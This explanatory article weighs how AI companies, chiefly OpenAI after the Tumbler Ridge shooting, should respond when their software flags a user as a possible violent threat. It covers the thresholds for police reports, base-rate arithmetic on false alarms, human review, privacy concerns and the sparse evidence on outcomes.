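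O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting users to police several months before the letter. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company reports them, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds.

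The published standard has changed less than these decisions suggest. According to Edelson, the earlier policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy statement from April, the company still reports users when their chats indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI applied nearly the same wording in 2025 and made no report, but says it would make one now, so users can't tell from the wording which chats will reach the police.

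The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that Justice Minister Sean Fraser told OpenAI the government would make changes itself if the company did not act quickly, and that ministers pointed to planned bills on privacy and online harms. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for reporting flagged users. Fortune (2026) reported that Eby called Altman's April apology to the town "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

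By September, victims' families and witnesses had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby said the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit in California later that month.

These lawsuits give OpenAI a strong reason to avoid missing another dangerous user. It probably faces less pressure to avoid false alarms, because someone who gets a police visit after a mistaken report may never learn that a chatbot company made the report.

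### Seven possible responses

The table compares seven of the many options a company has between ignoring a flag and calling the police. The information on OpenAI's policies comes from its April statement and from changes it announced on 30 October 2026, which *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes. The drawbacks are judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | OpenAI's policy |
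|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | A novelist or student gets no answer | An attacker gets practical help | Refuse instructions, tactics and planning that could meaningfully enable violence |
| Show crisis resources | Brief annoyance | A person in crisis may not find help | Show local resources and, in the most serious cases, direct people to emergency help |
| Restrict features | The user loses a chat or some access | The user keeps dwelling on violence | End chats that show a fixation on violence, and possibly pause the account after several |
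| Ban the account | The user loses the service and perhaps saved work | The user can keep planning with the chatbot | Ban users who try to plan or carry out violence, but allow appeals |
| Alert a parent or chosen contact | A relative learns something private, and may react badly | The family has no chance to lock up guns or find care | Alert linked parents to possible acute distress, or when a teenager loses an account over violence |
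| Send to human review | A stranger reads private chats | Nobody corrects the software's mistake | Have trained staff assess flagged chats in context |
| Tell the police | Officers may question, search or arrest a harmless person | Police lose a chance to prevent an attack | Report an imminent and credible risk to others |

A company can take some measures without evidence that a particular user is dangerous. Under the October changes, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even when a question looks harmless. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the limits for teenagers also cover security systems that someone could misuse. As a result, some people with good reasons for asking will not get an answer.

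A ban shuts down one account without stopping the person who uses it. The company also can no longer see what that person writes, unless it detects a new account. The ban in Tumbler Ridge therefore did little by itself to reduce the danger.

Van Rootselaar was 17 when OpenAI banned her account, so the company might have been able to alert a parent. But it didn't introduce parental controls until that September, and they work only if a parent and teenager link their accounts. It added alerts about bans for violence in July 2026. For adults, OpenAI said in April that it would soon let users choose a trusted contact to notify when they may need support.

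The right response also depends on who is in danger. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to point users toward help if they wrote about hurting themselves, but sent threats against others to human reviewers, who could call the police. A police visit may protect a potential victim, but it could frighten a suicidal person and make things worse.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to police. In one, a user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

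### Why most flags would be wrong

As in the example of smugglers on a highway, when the danger is rare, most flags are false alarms even if the software is very accurate. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that in one week, software wrongly flags one user in 100,000 and correctly flags all 100 users who pose a real threat.

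- False alarms: 1,200,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12,000
- Real threats: 100
- Share of flags that are correct: 100 ÷ 12,100 = 0.8 percent

So 120 of every 121 people the software flags are harmless. If each flag automatically went to the police, officers would receive reports on more than 600,000 harmless people a year.

Someone could still defend automatic reports, because a shooting is so much worse than an unnecessary police visit. Let b be the average benefit of reporting a real threat and c the average harm of a mistaken report. Reporting everyone is better than doing nothing if

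100b > 12,000c, or b > 120c

Many people would accept 120 unnecessary visits to stop one school shooting, but most threats are less serious than that, and police can't prevent every attack they hear about. If one in 20 reports of a real threat led police to prevent an attack, there would be 2,400 false alarms for each attack prevented. Police might also be slow to reach the 100 real threats if they had to work through 12,000 false alarms every week.

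The company can have staff read the flagged chats before it decides whom to report. At 15 minutes each, 12,100 flags a week would take 3,025 hours, or about 76 full-time reviewers. This is a modest expense for a company with 1.2 billion users, and having a stranger read a chat usually does less harm than a police visit. The action threshold is therefore much lower for review than for reporting, and a 0.8 percent chance that a flag is correct could justify a review.

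Suppose the first reviewers pass on 90 percent of the real threats and 1 percent of the false alarms. The odds that a case is real change as follows:

odds after review = odds before × P(passed on | real) ÷ P(passed on | false alarm)

The ratio of real threats to false alarms is (100 ÷ 12,000) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) = 0.75, or three real threats for every four false alarms. A second team then investigates these cases in more depth and passes on 90 percent of the real threats and 10 percent of the false alarms.

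| Stage | Real threats | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | 100 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| After first review | 90 | 120 | 43% |
| After second review | 81 | 12 | 87% |

With two reviews, the police receive 93 reports instead of 12,100, and most are correct. But the reviewers also dismiss 19 real threats that the software caught. If OpenAI's current judgement of the 2025 chats is right, Tumbler Ridge was a miss of this kind. A company that wants fewer misses can tell reviewers to pass on more cases, but the police will then receive more false alarms.

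The gain from review depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If the first team passed on 10 percent of false alarms instead of 1 percent, the second team would get 1,200 false alarms along with the 90 real threats. The police would then receive 120 false alarms and 81 real threats, so about 40 percent of the reports would be correct instead of 87 percent. The second team also helps only if it can spot mistakes that the first one missed. If a realistic passage from a crime novel fools the software and the first reviewer, it may fool the second too.

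Reviewers catch more errors when they have information that the model lacked, as in Allegheny County's child protection office. OpenAI's reviewers can look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time, but they normally can't find out whether a user owns a gun. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had the chats and the police had records of the guns and mental-health calls. A report would have given the police both, which is a good argument for reporting some cases that look doubtful from the chats alone. Such reports work best if they go to police who will check their records before deciding whether to visit.

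### Privacy and the fear of being reported

People sometimes tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone they know. Some are frightened by violent thoughts they don't want to act on. Others are writing fiction or describing abuse they have suffered. If they expect a stranger to read their chats and perhaps call the police, they may stop asking for help, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*.

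A chilling effect could also make detection worse. A careful attacker can switch to a model that runs on a home computer, where no company sees the chats. If enough dangerous users switched, a larger share of the remaining flags would be false alarms.

OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Parents who receive an alert get only what they need to keep their child safe, not the child's conversations. Defenders of reporting can add that confidentiality has limits elsewhere too. Therapists in California, for example, have had a duty since 1976 to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. But unlike a therapist, a reviewer doesn't know the person who wrote a remark and can't ask what it meant.

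Governments may also want to use flagged chats in new ways. In March 2026, Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to share it with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). A second review could find a threat that reviewers had missed, but it could also lead OpenAI to report people to the police over chats it had already dismissed.

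These objections don't rule out reporting a specific and credible plan to kill someone. They are stronger against reports based on vague or weak evidence, where more of the people reported are harmless. Nobody has established how many people avoid sensitive subjects for fear of being reported.

### Little evidence on what the reports achieve

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give a figure for any earlier quarter or say which countries were involved. The announcement also does not show how many reports led to arrests or charges, how many led to welfare checks (police visits to see whether someone is safe), or how many were about harmless people.

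OpenAI said the reports were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, then left with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

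His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he wrote, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies matter because a threat could read differently if the chatbot had suggested the scenario or encouraged it. He lost nearly two months of freedom because of the report, perhaps without ever meaning to act, but if he did mean to, it may have saved the boy's life.

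OpenAI's other statistics count requests from authorities, so they don't show how often the company contacts authorities itself. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. There were 10 in the previous six months, and OpenAI disclosed data in one of those 10 cases.

There is some evidence on parental alerts, but it concerns self-harm and eating disorders rather than violence. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes tests by a research group at the charity Common Sense Media. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. ChatGPT also failed to direct users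 to crisis help in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have.

The institute's results are a serious warning about missed cases, but they can't show how often alerts go out needlessly. They also can't show whether an alert helps, because the testers were not teenagers in danger. A parent who receives one might find a doctor or punish the child. To find out which happens more often, OpenAI or an outside researcher would have to follow up with families.

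OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with figures for the second half of 2026. Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing the number of reports to the police by country or the number of bans. Those numbers would not show whether the reports prevented violence. To find that out, the company would need to learn from the police what they found in each case and what happened to the person afterwards.

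Measuring misses is harder, because someone would have to find out what happened to the users OpenAI flagged but did not report. If the company gave the police their names to check, it would be reporting people it had decided not to report. An independent researcher bound by confidentiality could instead check a sample of those users against court records and publish only the totals.
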